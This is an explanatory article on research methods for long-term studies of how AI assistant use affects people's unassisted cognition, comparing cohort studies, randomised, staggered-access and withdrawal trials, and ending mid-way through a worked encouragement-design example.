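# How to design long-term studies of AI assistant use and cognition

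## What a long-term study of AI use and cognition has to establish

An AI assistant is a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot or an agent, that people ask to do or help with mental work like drafting a letter, solving an equation or explaining a test result. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, and people of college age send nearly half of its messages (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). Psychologists call handing mental work to an outside aid cognitive offloading. People did it with notebooks, calculators and satellite navigation long before chatbots. Researchers who study AI use and cognition want to know how offloading affects what people can do without the aid.

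Almost all of that research is short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,222 participants and found that 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant lowered performance once it was taken away. But they worry about the effects of years of daily use. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field in October 2026 and found evidence that mostly covered minutes to weeks. Among the randomised experiments in its main table, the longest wait before an unassisted test was three months. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), the critical gap is that nobody has followed people through several years of language-model use while measuring attention, working memory and writing.

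The reasons for measuring only immediate gains are partly practical. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and found equal immediate gains, but it did not measure retention. Doing so would have delayed its release, and the AI tutors could have been out of date by then. Keeping a large sample for months is also expensive. Outdated assistants are a bigger problem for a ten-year study, because the assistant may have changed almost completely by the end, even if its name is the same.

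### One person, two histories

The causal question is how one person's later unassisted performance would differ under two histories of AI use. Unassisted performance is how well the person does a task when no AI is available.

Suppose a student starts using an AI assistant at 15, and at 25 she is tested on writing an argument from a set of documents without it. Y(a) is her score if the assistant drafted most of her written work for those ten years, and Y(b) is her score if she wrote the drafts herself, with the same parents and school. The effect of the AI use is Y(a) − Y(b). Nobody can observe this difference for her, because only one of the two histories happens. Researchers can only estimate an average effect over many people, using some people's scores in place of the scores others would have had under the other history. Most disputes over method are about which people can be compared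 in this way.

A study can answer the question only if it specifies both histories in more detail than "AI" and "no AI". *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) describes two people who each use an assistant ten times, one to polish language and the other to produce the core argument. Their usage counts are equal, but they have practised very different things. A useful measure of cumulative exposure, meaning a person's total AI use up to a given date, therefore has to weight that use by kind as well as amount.

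A person who never used AI would still be exposed to it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, which is a person's own use, and ambient exposure, which is the AI that reaches people through institutions, media and other people whether or not they use it. A student who never opens a chatbot may still have a teacher who plans lessons with one and classmates who submit essays written by one. Comparing her with a heavy user can reveal an effect of personal exposure given the level of ambient exposure at the time, but it will miss any effect that ambient exposure has on both of them.

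Then there is time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year of use shifts the student's score by *d* points and that a share *r* of any earlier shift survives into the next year. After *n* years the total shift is

*d* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

If *d* is a loss of one point a year and *r* = 0, she stays one point down however long she uses the assistant. With *r* = 0.5 the loss never exceeds two points, and with *r* = 1 it reaches ten points after ten years. Real effects may not follow this simple rule, and *d* could change sign as she learns to use the assistant better or worse. A short experiment estimates something like *d*, for a session instead of a year, but provides almost no information about *r*. Liu and colleagues accordingly make their warning conditional on such effects accumulating.

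A long-term study cannot use people's performance with AI as a measure of their performance without it, because the two can move in opposite directions. In a field experiment cited by Riva and colleagues, unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised high-school students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their later exam results by 17%. AI assistants also improve over a decade, so a student's assisted scores could rise every year even if her own ability stayed the same.

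Riva and colleagues argue for measuring unassisted ability even if the assistant is always at hand, because people need that ability to notice the assistant's errors, supervise it and carry on when it fails. They allow that delegating a subtask can extend what a person is able to do overall. Some skills may be well worth trading away, as foraging was once people could buy food in shops, but deciding which ones requires knowing what people would lose by giving them up.

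### Skills never acquired, skills that decay, and basic abilities

"Cognition" covers outcomes that need quite different studies. In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned behaviours, supported by relevant knowledge, for getting a task done, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities, such as working memory and selective attention, that all skills draw on. People acquire and maintain skills through practice, so offloading can prevent them from learning a skill or cause them to lose one they already have.

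To detect a skill that never formed, researchers have to recruit people before they learn it, usually children, students or trainees. They then have to compare them with similar people who learned with less AI or with a different kind of help. A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because a student's writing may improve every year from 15 to 25 and still end up well below where it would have been. The study must also last as long as the learning does, which is a term for a programming library and most of secondary school and university for analytical writing. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank, compares the task to a paediatrician's growth chart, on which a child can grow steadily and still fall behind the norm for her age. But if nearly all children use AI, a newly calculated norm will shift with them and hide the change,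 so the norm has to come from an earlier period or from children with a different exposure to AI.

Studying decay requires the opposite population, people who already have the skill and ideally have a score on record from before AI arrived. A fall from a person's own baseline is informative here, and it may appear within months, as in the before-and-after study of endoscopists that Cash and colleagues cite as a possible case. Following these people for longer can show whether the loss levels off and whether a little practice restores the skill. Cash and colleagues list as open questions how much initial skill protects against decay and how often people would need refresher training. To answer them, a study has to recruit people with a range of skill levels, retrain them, and test them more than once.

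Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities. Decades of research on cognitive training have mostly found that people improve only on the tasks they practice, which suggests that these abilities are hard to change in either direction. Schooling is a partial exception because it is associated with modest changes, and they leave open whether many years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have an effect of similar size. If schooling is the right comparison, researchers should expect a small effect that takes years to build. They would need a large sample, since detecting an effect half as big with the same reliability takes about four times as many people, and the participants would have to span a wide range of ages, starting young.

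A separate box in the same article describes an experiment on knowledge, in which people who read up on a topic with an AI spent less time on it and learned less than people who used a web search. A long-term study has to test knowledge much as it would test a skill that a person has yet to acquire, at a later date and without the AI.

Confusing these outcomes leads to bad inferences. For example, stable working memory among 45-year-old office workers is not evidence that 15-year-olds are learning to write.

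### Gains as well as losses

Each of these outcomes could also improve. Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates an ordinary chatbot for a timed assignment and found higher scores on unaided tests, both immediately and a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this result with trials that found losses or no detectable difference, and results tend to be better when people do more of the thinking themselves. If explanations on demand help a student a little each week and the help lasts, she could be well ahead after ten years. The formula above applies whether *d* is positive or negative.

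Long-term evidence on digital technology other than AI gives some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be because sharper people take up more technology, and the result may not apply to AI, which can do tasks such as writing an essay that a search engine leaves to the user. Still, the finding runs against long-standing predictions of "digital dementia", and a study designed to detect only decline could not have found it.

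For *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered 584 empirical papers, 21 of them on AI. They deliberately included only work on negative effects, and they note that such a collection cannot show the net effect. A long-term study therefore has to include, from the start, skills that an assistant might plausibly teach, and test for change in both directions. It also has to look beyond the average effect, because Parikh and colleagues suggest that moderate use could help while extreme use harms, and an average across both could be near zero.

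### The working vocabulary

The student who starts using AI at 15 can illustrate most of the terms researchers use. The exposure is her AI use, whose effect researchers want to measure. The outcome is what that use may affect, in this case her unassisted writing at 25.

A confounder affects both AI use and writing skill, and so can create or hide an association between them. A student's parents' education is a likely confounder. In the US survey data that Parikh and colleagues present, 73% of adults without a high-school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. If children follow the same pattern, and children of graduates also write better for other reasons, AI will look more beneficial than it is. Confounding can also make AI look harmful, because students may turn to the assistant when they find writing hard.

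A secular trend is a long-run change in a whole population, such as a fall in reading scores that began before chatbots existed. It would affect our student whether or not she used AI. Her birth cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years. A cohort study, by contrast, can include people of any age. It follows a group over time and compares members with different exposures.

In a randomised trial, researchers would randomly assign pupils to get the assistant or not, or to get different versions of it, so that on average the groups don't otherwise differ at the start. In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who gets access almost at random. For example, a school district might block chatbots in the same year that a similar neighbouring district allows them, for reasons unrelated to how well the pupils write.

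### Where the evidence stands, and four ways to extend it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judges that relying on AI for cognitive tasks may harm critical thinking and memory in some contexts, but calls the research "nascent". Little of it follows people over time, and outside researchers have limited access to data on how people use these systems. That makes it hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. The report considers this difficulty especially relevant in education, where early habits may shape how skills develop. Nine months later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still concludes that the surveys linking heavier use to weaker critical thinking do not establish a decline in skill.

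Researchers propose four ways forward:

- Large cohort studies would follow many people for years as they choose their own AI use; AIR's *The AI Century Study*, planned by the American Institutes for Research, would do so for a hundred years without intervening.
- Randomised trials would assign access or a style of use by lottery, and they are among the designs eligible for up to £2.5 million under the Education Endowment Foundation's *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*, with first findings due in 2027.
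- Natural experiments would exploit uneven exposure that already exists, as *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) does by comparing maths problems that students can paste into a chatbot with problems that they cannot.
- Analyses of population trends would look for a break in test scores, across calendar years or birth cohorts, as AI spread.

Advocates of these approaches disagree on three points. The first is whether any pattern in population data can separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed in the same years. The second is whether anyone can measure a person's AI use accurately over a long enough period, when both the tools and people's habits keep changing. The third is whether good records of people's backgrounds can remove most confounding. Cohort researchers believe they can, while those who favour trials doubt that any list of recorded differences is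 ever complete. Everyone in the field needs a test of unassisted thinking that measures the same thing in the tenth year as in the first, and finding one may be harder than recruiting participants.

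## The case for following large cohorts

Epidemiologists study how exposures such as smoking, diet and air pollution affect the health of whole populations, often over decades. Parikh and colleagues argue that epidemiologists should study AI in the same way. They compare short, single-task experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory, which can show how the body handles sugar but not what twenty years of eating does to a person.

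A widely cited experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues shows how little exposure a study can involve. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reports that the experiment's 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Each person wrote for an hour in total, and the results concern brain activity and behaviour during the task, so they can't establish a lasting change.

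AI companies hold much longer records, but only of people who use their products. Parikh and colleagues compare research on such logs to studying the effects of smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. Studies of cognition also need to measure what people can do without the assistant, which the logs don't record.

A cohort study would follow both users and non-users of AI and test them without it. In the literature that Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed, the typical study measured about 100 people once, and the AI papers relied heavily on self-reports from adults and university students. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) is an exception, with three waves two to three months apart, but those waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined partway through.

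Cohorts need to be large partly because AI use takes many forms. Suppose one adult in ten uses an assistant daily, and a quarter of those let it write their first drafts. A sample of 1,163 would contain about 29 such people, and a sample of 20,000 about 500.

### Exposure through other people

Personal and ambient exposure call for different methods. Researchers can measure a person's own AI use and follow it in a cohort. To study ambient exposure, they usually have to compare places or periods, such as school systems that grade essays with AI and systems that don't, because everyone within one system gets roughly the same exposure. The pollution analogy is weaker here because smog is local, while a single model update can change what millions of people see wherever they live. There may be no unexposed place to use for comparison.

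People also can't report exposure that they don't notice. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a late-2024 study by Gallup and Telescope in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised they did. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), guidance from the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends that household surveys ask only about conscious use. That is sensible for a questionnaire, but cohort researchers then have to measure unnoticed use in other ways, for example by asking schools how teachers use AI and employers which tools they have installed.

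Ambient exposure also undermines the usual comparison of users with non-users. That comparison relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which is that one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's outcome and that the exposure comes in a single version.

One student's use of AI can affect other students. If half of a class hands in essays drafted by a chatbot, the teacher may respond by setting fewer essays. Everyone then practises less, including the students who never used the chatbot, and a comparison within the class would miss that loss. Parikh and colleagues discuss a similar problem with algorithmic feeds, where one person's behaviour changes what the system shows to others, and they recommend methods that model the network of contacts. In a study of students, this would probably mean recruiting whole classes and many schools.

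An assistant adapts to its user, so the same chatbot may give one student finished answers and another student hints. A study that pools these students estimates an average effect across the versions they happened to get, and that average may change with the next model.

### Where AI sits in a causal model

Depending on the research question, AI use can be the exposure whose effect researchers want to measure, or it can play one of three other roles described by Parikh and colleagues. An analyst who confuses the roles will adjust for the wrong variables. Parikh and colleagues take their examples mostly from health, but each role has a counterpart in cognition.

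In a study of screen time and reading, AI use can be a confounder. A teenager who uses an assistant for schoolwork spends more time on a screen and may also read less of the set texts. If the researchers ignore AI use, they may blame screens in general for an effect of the assistant.

In a study of family income and maths results, AI use could instead be a mediator, meaning a step on the path from cause to effect. Richer families may pay for a better assistant, which may explain maths better. Adjusting for AI use would then remove part of the income effect the researchers set out to measure.

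AI may also act as an effect modifier, which changes how strongly two other things are related. An extra hour of homework a week may improve a student's writing if she does it herself but do little if the assistant does it. Findings about homework from before 2023 might therefore not hold for students who have an assistant. Parikh and colleagues describe the mediator and modifier roles as hypotheses that still lack direct evidence.

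### From a depression study to a writing study

Parikh and colleagues sketch one design for measuring the effect of sustained chatbot use on new cases of depression among adolescents. The table shows it alongside a version for unassisted writing that follows the same template.

| | Chatbot use and depression | AI use and unassisted writing |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 13 to 17, no earlier diagnosis of depression | Age 10, at any level of ability; separately, working adults with an earlier test score |
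| Start of follow-up | Not specified | First test, before regular AI use where possible |
| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from self-reports and app logs | Cumulative AI use by kind, plus AI use by schools and employers |
| Outcome | A score of 11 or more on a depression questionnaire for adolescents, or a clinical diagnosis | Change in scores on writing tasks without AI |
| Confounders | Earlier mental health, socioeconomic status, social media use, peer relationships | Earlier test scores, parents' education, school, other screen use |
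| Waves | Not specified | Questions about AI use every few months, tests every year or two |
| Length | 12 months | At least eight years for the children |
| Refreshment samples | Not specified | New ten-year-olds every two or three years |

The paper lists several likely difficulties with the depression study. "Daily use" changes meaning as platforms change, and the chatbot itself changes between measurements. Time with a chatbot displaces other activities, and losing those activities may be what causes any harm. Adolescents who are prone to depression may also seek out chatbots for support. A writing study would face the same difficulties, except that the people who may seek out chatbots would be struggling writers.

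Researchers studying depression can exclude adolescents who have already had it and count new cases among the rest. Writing skill has no comparable onset, so a study of it has to admit everyone and measure change from each person's own baseline.

The timing of the first test therefore matters. Two-thirds of US teenagers have already used a chatbot, according to figures that Parikh and colleagues cite, so those who haven't are probably unusual. If a student enters after two years of heavy use, her first score already includes any early loss. The study would then find no effect if she progressed normally from there. Recruiting children at ten reduces this problem. For adults who already use AI, a test score from before 2023 can serve as the baseline.

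To measure exposure, Ru recommends recording what people repeatedly do with AI, such as whether they still define the problem and write the first version themselves, and whether they do more checking over time. Ru also recommends having participants regularly do short tasks without AI.

Proposals for the spacing of waves differ. *The Cognitive Divergence* suggests testing attention every six months for three to five years. The Understanding America Study, an online panel of US adults, repeats its cognitive tests about every two years. Gatz, Darling and colleagues (2026), in *An online population-representative longitudinal cognitive dataset from the Understanding America Study*, defend that interval as a way to limit the burden on participants and practice effects, which are gains from having taken a test before. Questions about AI use don't cause practice effects, and use changes quickly,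 so researchers can ask about it every few months and test cognition less often.

How long the study should run depends on how fast the possible outcomes diverge. The illustrative formula from the previous section gives an example, with a new loss of one point each year. If half of any earlier loss remains each year, the total is 1 point after one year, 1.5 after two and 1.9 after five. If all of it remains, the totals are 1, 2 and 5. A twelve-month study can't distinguish a loss that levels off from one that keeps growing, and with realistic measurement error two years might not be enough either. The children's study also has to last through most of secondary school.

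Refreshment samples are groups of new participants who join later to replace some of the people who drop out and keep the sample similar to the population. They matter more than usual here, because a child who turns ten in 2032 will grow up with different assistants from one who turned ten in 2027. But new recruits have no record from before AI, so they can't fully replace the original members who leave.

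### What national surveys have found

The survey figures in Parikh and colleagues' paper come from AmeriSpeak, a panel run by the research organisation NORC. In June 2025, NORC asked 1,163 US adults on the panel 14 questions from Brookings. Of these adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Daily use was 20 to 21% among people with at least some college education and 8% among those without. About 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of White and 9% of Hispanic adults, though the groups were small.

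NORC did not measure health outcomes in that survey, and Parikh and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes. Whether this was true depends on what counts as representative. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, January 2026) had reported that, among 20,847 people, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Perlis and colleagues call the sample nationally representative, but it came from an internet survey that did not select people at random.

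Random selection is an advantage, but low participation reduces it. NORC recruits about 24% of the households it selects for AmeriSpeak, 82% of those stay, and 20 to 70% of members take part in a given survey. Together, these rates mean a survey reaches only about 4 to 14% of its intended sample. NORC weights the answers to compensate.

The Perlis group also followed some people over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), using three survey waves between June 2024 and January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. They found no evidence that frequent AI use increased depressive symptoms. But only 3,109 of the 19,099 people at baseline had follow-up data, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. If frequent users came back at the same rate as everyone else, fewer than 500 of them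 had follow-up data. The result is evidence against a large effect within a few months, but it is little evidence about a small effect over years.

Repeated waves can also help show which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single-question measure. People who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but their chatbot use did not significantly predict their later scores. A single survey could have shown only that lonely people use chatbots. Even with several waves, the answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness, and a study of critical thinking could have the same problem.

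### Cohorts that could take on the question

None of these studies measured cognition as an outcome, but the Understanding America Study tests it. Its cognitive file covers 21,526 adults, about 14,800 of whom took their first test by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. The tests include number series, verbal analogies and word recall, many in two alternating versions, and researchers can link the scores to other surveys that the same people complete. For a study of AI, the drawbacks are that the panel has no one under 18 and that people take the tests at home on their own devices, so researchers would need some way to rule out help from an assistant.

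Panels can already record AI use over time. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a randomly recruited panel of 12,224 US residents twice, a year apart. People with above-median cognitive ability were more likely to use language models, and many of the gaps between groups seemed to be widening. So a study that only compared the later scores of users and non-users would probably make AI's effects look better than they are. Researchers can correct for this with ability scores from before people started using AI, which is a strong reason to build on existing panels.

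The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study is the obvious candidate for adolescents. Brookings, in its commentary on cognitive stunting, names it as a possible way to track children's thinking skills. The study enrolled 11,880 children at about age ten across 21 US sites and has kept 95% of them, according to Psychiatric News (2026), but it is nearing its planned end just as its participants reach adulthood. The ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies* lists screen-use questionnaires and phone-app logs but no measure specifically of AI use, and the public notes for the 7.0 data release (2026) mention none. The app logs might still show when some participants opened a chatbot, but not what they asked it to do.

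In Britain, Understanding Society has interviewed people aged ten and over every year since 2009, starting with about 40,000 households, according to Verian's *IP17 technical report* (2025). Its age range and yearly interviews would suit the writing study well if researchers added tests and detailed questions about AI. The US Census Bureau has also started asking about AI, but USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* describes results in which adults reported whether anyone in their household had used it. Those answers are of little use for a study of individuals, since a parent may be using AI while the child takes the test. The American Institutes for Research's planned hundred-year study could be designed around AI use from the start, but it would have no scores from before AI.

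Delaying a cohort study makes it harder to recruit people who don't use AI, because they are becoming scarcer. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in a year, according to Pew Research Center figures in Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*. The remaining non-users are not a random group. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* reported that in the same Pew survey, 83% of non-users said they weren't interested and 55% said they didn't know how to use chatbots. A cohort that starts in 2030 may have to compare heavy users with light users, or different kinds of use, instead of users with non-users.

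### The risk of presuming harm

Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that personal and ambient exposure can be hard to distinguish. People choose to open a feed, for example, but an algorithm determines its contents. They are also unsure how far their argument extends, since it might apply to recommendation systems and predictive policing as well as to chatbots.

Their more serious worry is that comparing AI use to pollution makes it sound like a disease. Nobody benefits from breathing soot, so a pollution researcher can treat zero exposure as the ideal and look for damage above it. With AI, zero exposure may itself be a disadvantage. They describe exclusion from AI as a kind of deprivation, and a student without an assistant may have nobody else at home to explain algebra to her.

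A cohort should include both people who were denied access to AI and people who chose to avoid it. The study should record which group each person belongs to, because the two groups may have very different scores for reasons unrelated to AI.

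## The case for randomising AI use

People who avoid AI or can't get it may differ from users in ways that no questionnaire covers. Researchers who favour trials would therefore decide by lottery who uses an assistant. The groups would then differ only by chance, even in characteristics that nobody thought to measure, and those differences would shrink as the sample grows.

One of the experiments by Liu and colleagues shows how misleading it can be to compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. They gave a random half of their participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then tested everyone without it. Of the 308 people who had the assistant, 37 said they hadn't used it. Those 37 solved 89% of the test problems, while the 271 users solved about 68%, a difference of 21 percentage points. But the control group, which had no AI at all, solved only 77%, so the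 37 non-users were evidently unusual. In the randomised comparison, everyone given the assistant, whether or not they used it, scored on average six points lower than the control group.

Adjusting for ability would have helped only a little. Liu and colleagues gave everyone a pretest of three easy problems, and abstainers and users scored similarly. Comparing each person's change since the pretest still leaves a gap of about 17 points between the two groups. A better pretest might have helped more, but the researchers would have had to know in advance what set the abstainers apart.

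### What the best-known experiments found

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments and analysed data from 1,058 of the 1,222 US adults they recruited online. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with a chat assistant that had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and they tried three more problems. They solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

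An exclusion rule may have caused part of that gap. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the assistant. The rule excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on the pretest instead, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. The third experiment used reading comprehension and found 76% against 89%.

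Some of the loss may be because people were trying less, since those who had used AI also tended to skip more problems. Everyone took the test immediately, so Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Nobody came back for a second session, so the experiments can't show whether more use would have added to the loss.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Others used a guarded tutor, which had the solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes and was instructed to give hints but not answers. The control classes had only their books and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam with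 no aids.

In the working-paper version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the control classes averaged 32 out of 100 on the exams. The plain chatbot lowered this by 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, which other papers quote as a 17% fall. The guarded tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores, although it had more than doubled the pupils' practice scores. Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so a study that relied on their own impressions would have missed the loss.

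One criticism is that the plain chatbot gave correct answers to the practice problems only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it, so pupils may have learned its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues found only weak signs of this in the exam results and concluded that the main problem was pupils asking for answers instead of working them out. Liu and colleagues' results support this conclusion, because their assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards. Another weakness is that the control classes had no laptops. But the classes with the guarded tutor had laptops and did no worse than the controls, so laptops alone probably don't explain the result.

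Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the trial also covered one subject in one school when chatbots were new, and that it measured only short-term outcomes. Each exam covered what the pupils had just practised, and the main result is an average over the four sessions. That average doesn't show whether pupils fell further behind each time or what they could do a term later.

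Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* looks more like a study of accumulation, because the same people came back over four months. In groups of 18, participants wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). In a fourth session, chatbot users wrote unaided and unaided writers used the chatbot. The researchers reported that chatbot users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and the poorest recall of their own essays, and that these effects did not fully disappear after the switch. They called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

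Only 18 of the 54 participants completed the fourth session, which is about nine in each direction if the groups were equal. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, the original paper, calculate that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They also object that:

- the researchers limited their statistical tests of brain connections to 1,000 without clearly explaining how they chose them;
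- participants in the fourth session wrote on prompts they had seen before, so familiarity could have changed the results;
- weaker connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation as well as less thinking;
- people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as unaided writers could, which is hard to square with the idea that more outside help means more debt.

To control for familiarity, Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups that keep the same tool and write on a familiar prompt. With those groups and several times as many people, the design could test for accumulation. The fourth session is a reason to run that study, but it is very weak evidence of what the study would find.

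*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the work of Liu, Bastani and others and concludes that their results do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. Trials with a delayed test provide slightly more evidence about durability, but their results differ in direction. Contractor and Reyes found that AI access raised students' unaided test scores by 7.2 percentage points immediately and by 3.9 points a week later, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gain faded. Romero's summary in *How AI Affects Your Brain According to the Studies* (2026) reports that, in a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, people who had studied with ChatGPT scored about 58% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with about 69% for those who had studied without it.

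Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other studies and found a gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so losses aren't the typical result either. Many studies in this literature use specially designed tutors, so the average may overstate the benefit of an ordinary chatbot. In any case, a delayed test can only show how much of an earlier effect survives, not what happens to someone who keeps using AI day after day.

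### A month of repeated use

Research on companionship offers a better design for a long trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same language model, from cold and formal to warm and personal, and assigned them at random. "Dose" in this study means how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, not hours of use.

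The study also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In this factorial design, every participant counts in all three comparisons, so researchers can answer three questions with one sample.

The outcomes were mainly psychosocial, such as attachment and wellbeing, but they show why repeated sessions matter. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was four points. People's sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, mostly in the final week. A single-session trial would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warm chatbots and missed the growing attachment. Unexpectedly, people liked the moderately warm versions best, which a trial with only the coldest and warmest versions would not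 have found.

For comparison, Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later. This helps to separate the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of a month passing. But they ran it as a separate trial rather than randomly assigning people to one conversation or 21, and people who agree to chat every weekday may be unusual.

A trial of cognition could randomly assign people both to a type of assistant (one that gives hints, one that writes outlines or one that writes full drafts) and to four, 12 or 24 weeks of use. Everyone would write without AI at the start, at the end and after a further month without the assistant. If full drafts harmed people's unaided writing more after 24 weeks than after four, and the difference was still there a month later, that would be good evidence that the harm accumulates.

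Most of the longer trials so far have studied feelings. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe controlled studies lasting three to 12 weeks, with outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and how human the chatbot seemed. Contractor and Reyes mention a more relevant 12-week trial in chess training. Some players received AI tips automatically at key moments, while others could also ask for them. Every player had AI, so the trial compared ways of using it and can't show what players would have learned without it.

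### Staggered access and withdrawal

Few schools will deny half their pupils an AI assistant for years. A staggered-access trial avoids this by giving all pupils the assistant eventually and using a lottery to decide when they get it.

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, did this in a university course on mathematical proof. Of 153 students, 75 got two AI tools after the first midterm exam and the other 78 got them after the second. One tool was a chatbot, and the other commented on proofs that students had already attempted. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework while only it had access. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on the second midterm, which students took without AI. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), apparently an earlier report of the same trial, found that the homework gap disappeared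 once the other students got the tools.

With about 75 students in each group, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about half a standard deviation, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier scores. The exam result is therefore compatible with a modest gain or loss. Once everyone had access, each additional 100 chatbot messages was associated with an exam score about three points lower. But students chose how much to use the chatbot, and the less confident ones used it more, so that comparison is confounded.

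A staggered trial can also show whether an effect lasts. Suppose again that each period of use lowers a student's score by one point, and that a share *r* of any earlier loss carries over into the next period. After the first term, the early group is one point behind. In the second term both groups use AI, so the new losses cancel out and only the remainder of the first loss, *r* points, separates them. Dividing the second gap by the first gives an estimate of *r*, which one-session experiments can't provide. This assumes that a term of AI use has the same effect on a beginner as on an experienced user.

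In a randomised withdrawal trial, researchers recruit people who already use AI regularly and ask a random half to stop. Medical researchers use the same design to find out whether patients still need a drug. The design suits adults who already have a skill, and it does not require a group of people who have never used AI.

The table shows the gap in points between the groups after one, two and three terms, under the same assumptions.

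| Design | No loss survives (*r* = 0) | Half survives (*r* = 0.5) | All survives (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI against no AI throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Staggered access, second group starts in term two | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Withdrawal, half of regular users stop | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 1, 2, 3 |

After one term, every cell contains the same number. A trial that stops there can't distinguish a temporary loss from a permanent one, however many people take part.

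Withdrawal trials can miss permanent damage, a limitation the table doesn't show. If years of use have already done permanent damage and further use does no more, people who stop will score the same as people who continue, just as they would if AI had never done any harm. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need scores from before people started using AI, which is another reason to recruit from panels that have them. People who stop may also do badly for a few weeks while they get used to working without AI, so the trial has to test them several times.

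### Encouragement, with a worked example

Researchers can also leave everyone free to use AI and randomise only an encouragement, such as a free subscription, a short lesson or regular reminders. Such an offer could reach people who don't already use AI, since more than half of non-users in the Pew survey said they didn't know how to use chatbots.

Suppose that after a year, the encouraged group uses AI for two hours a week more than the other group and scores 0.05 standard deviations lower on an unassisted test. The estimated effect is the difference in scores divided by the difference in use:

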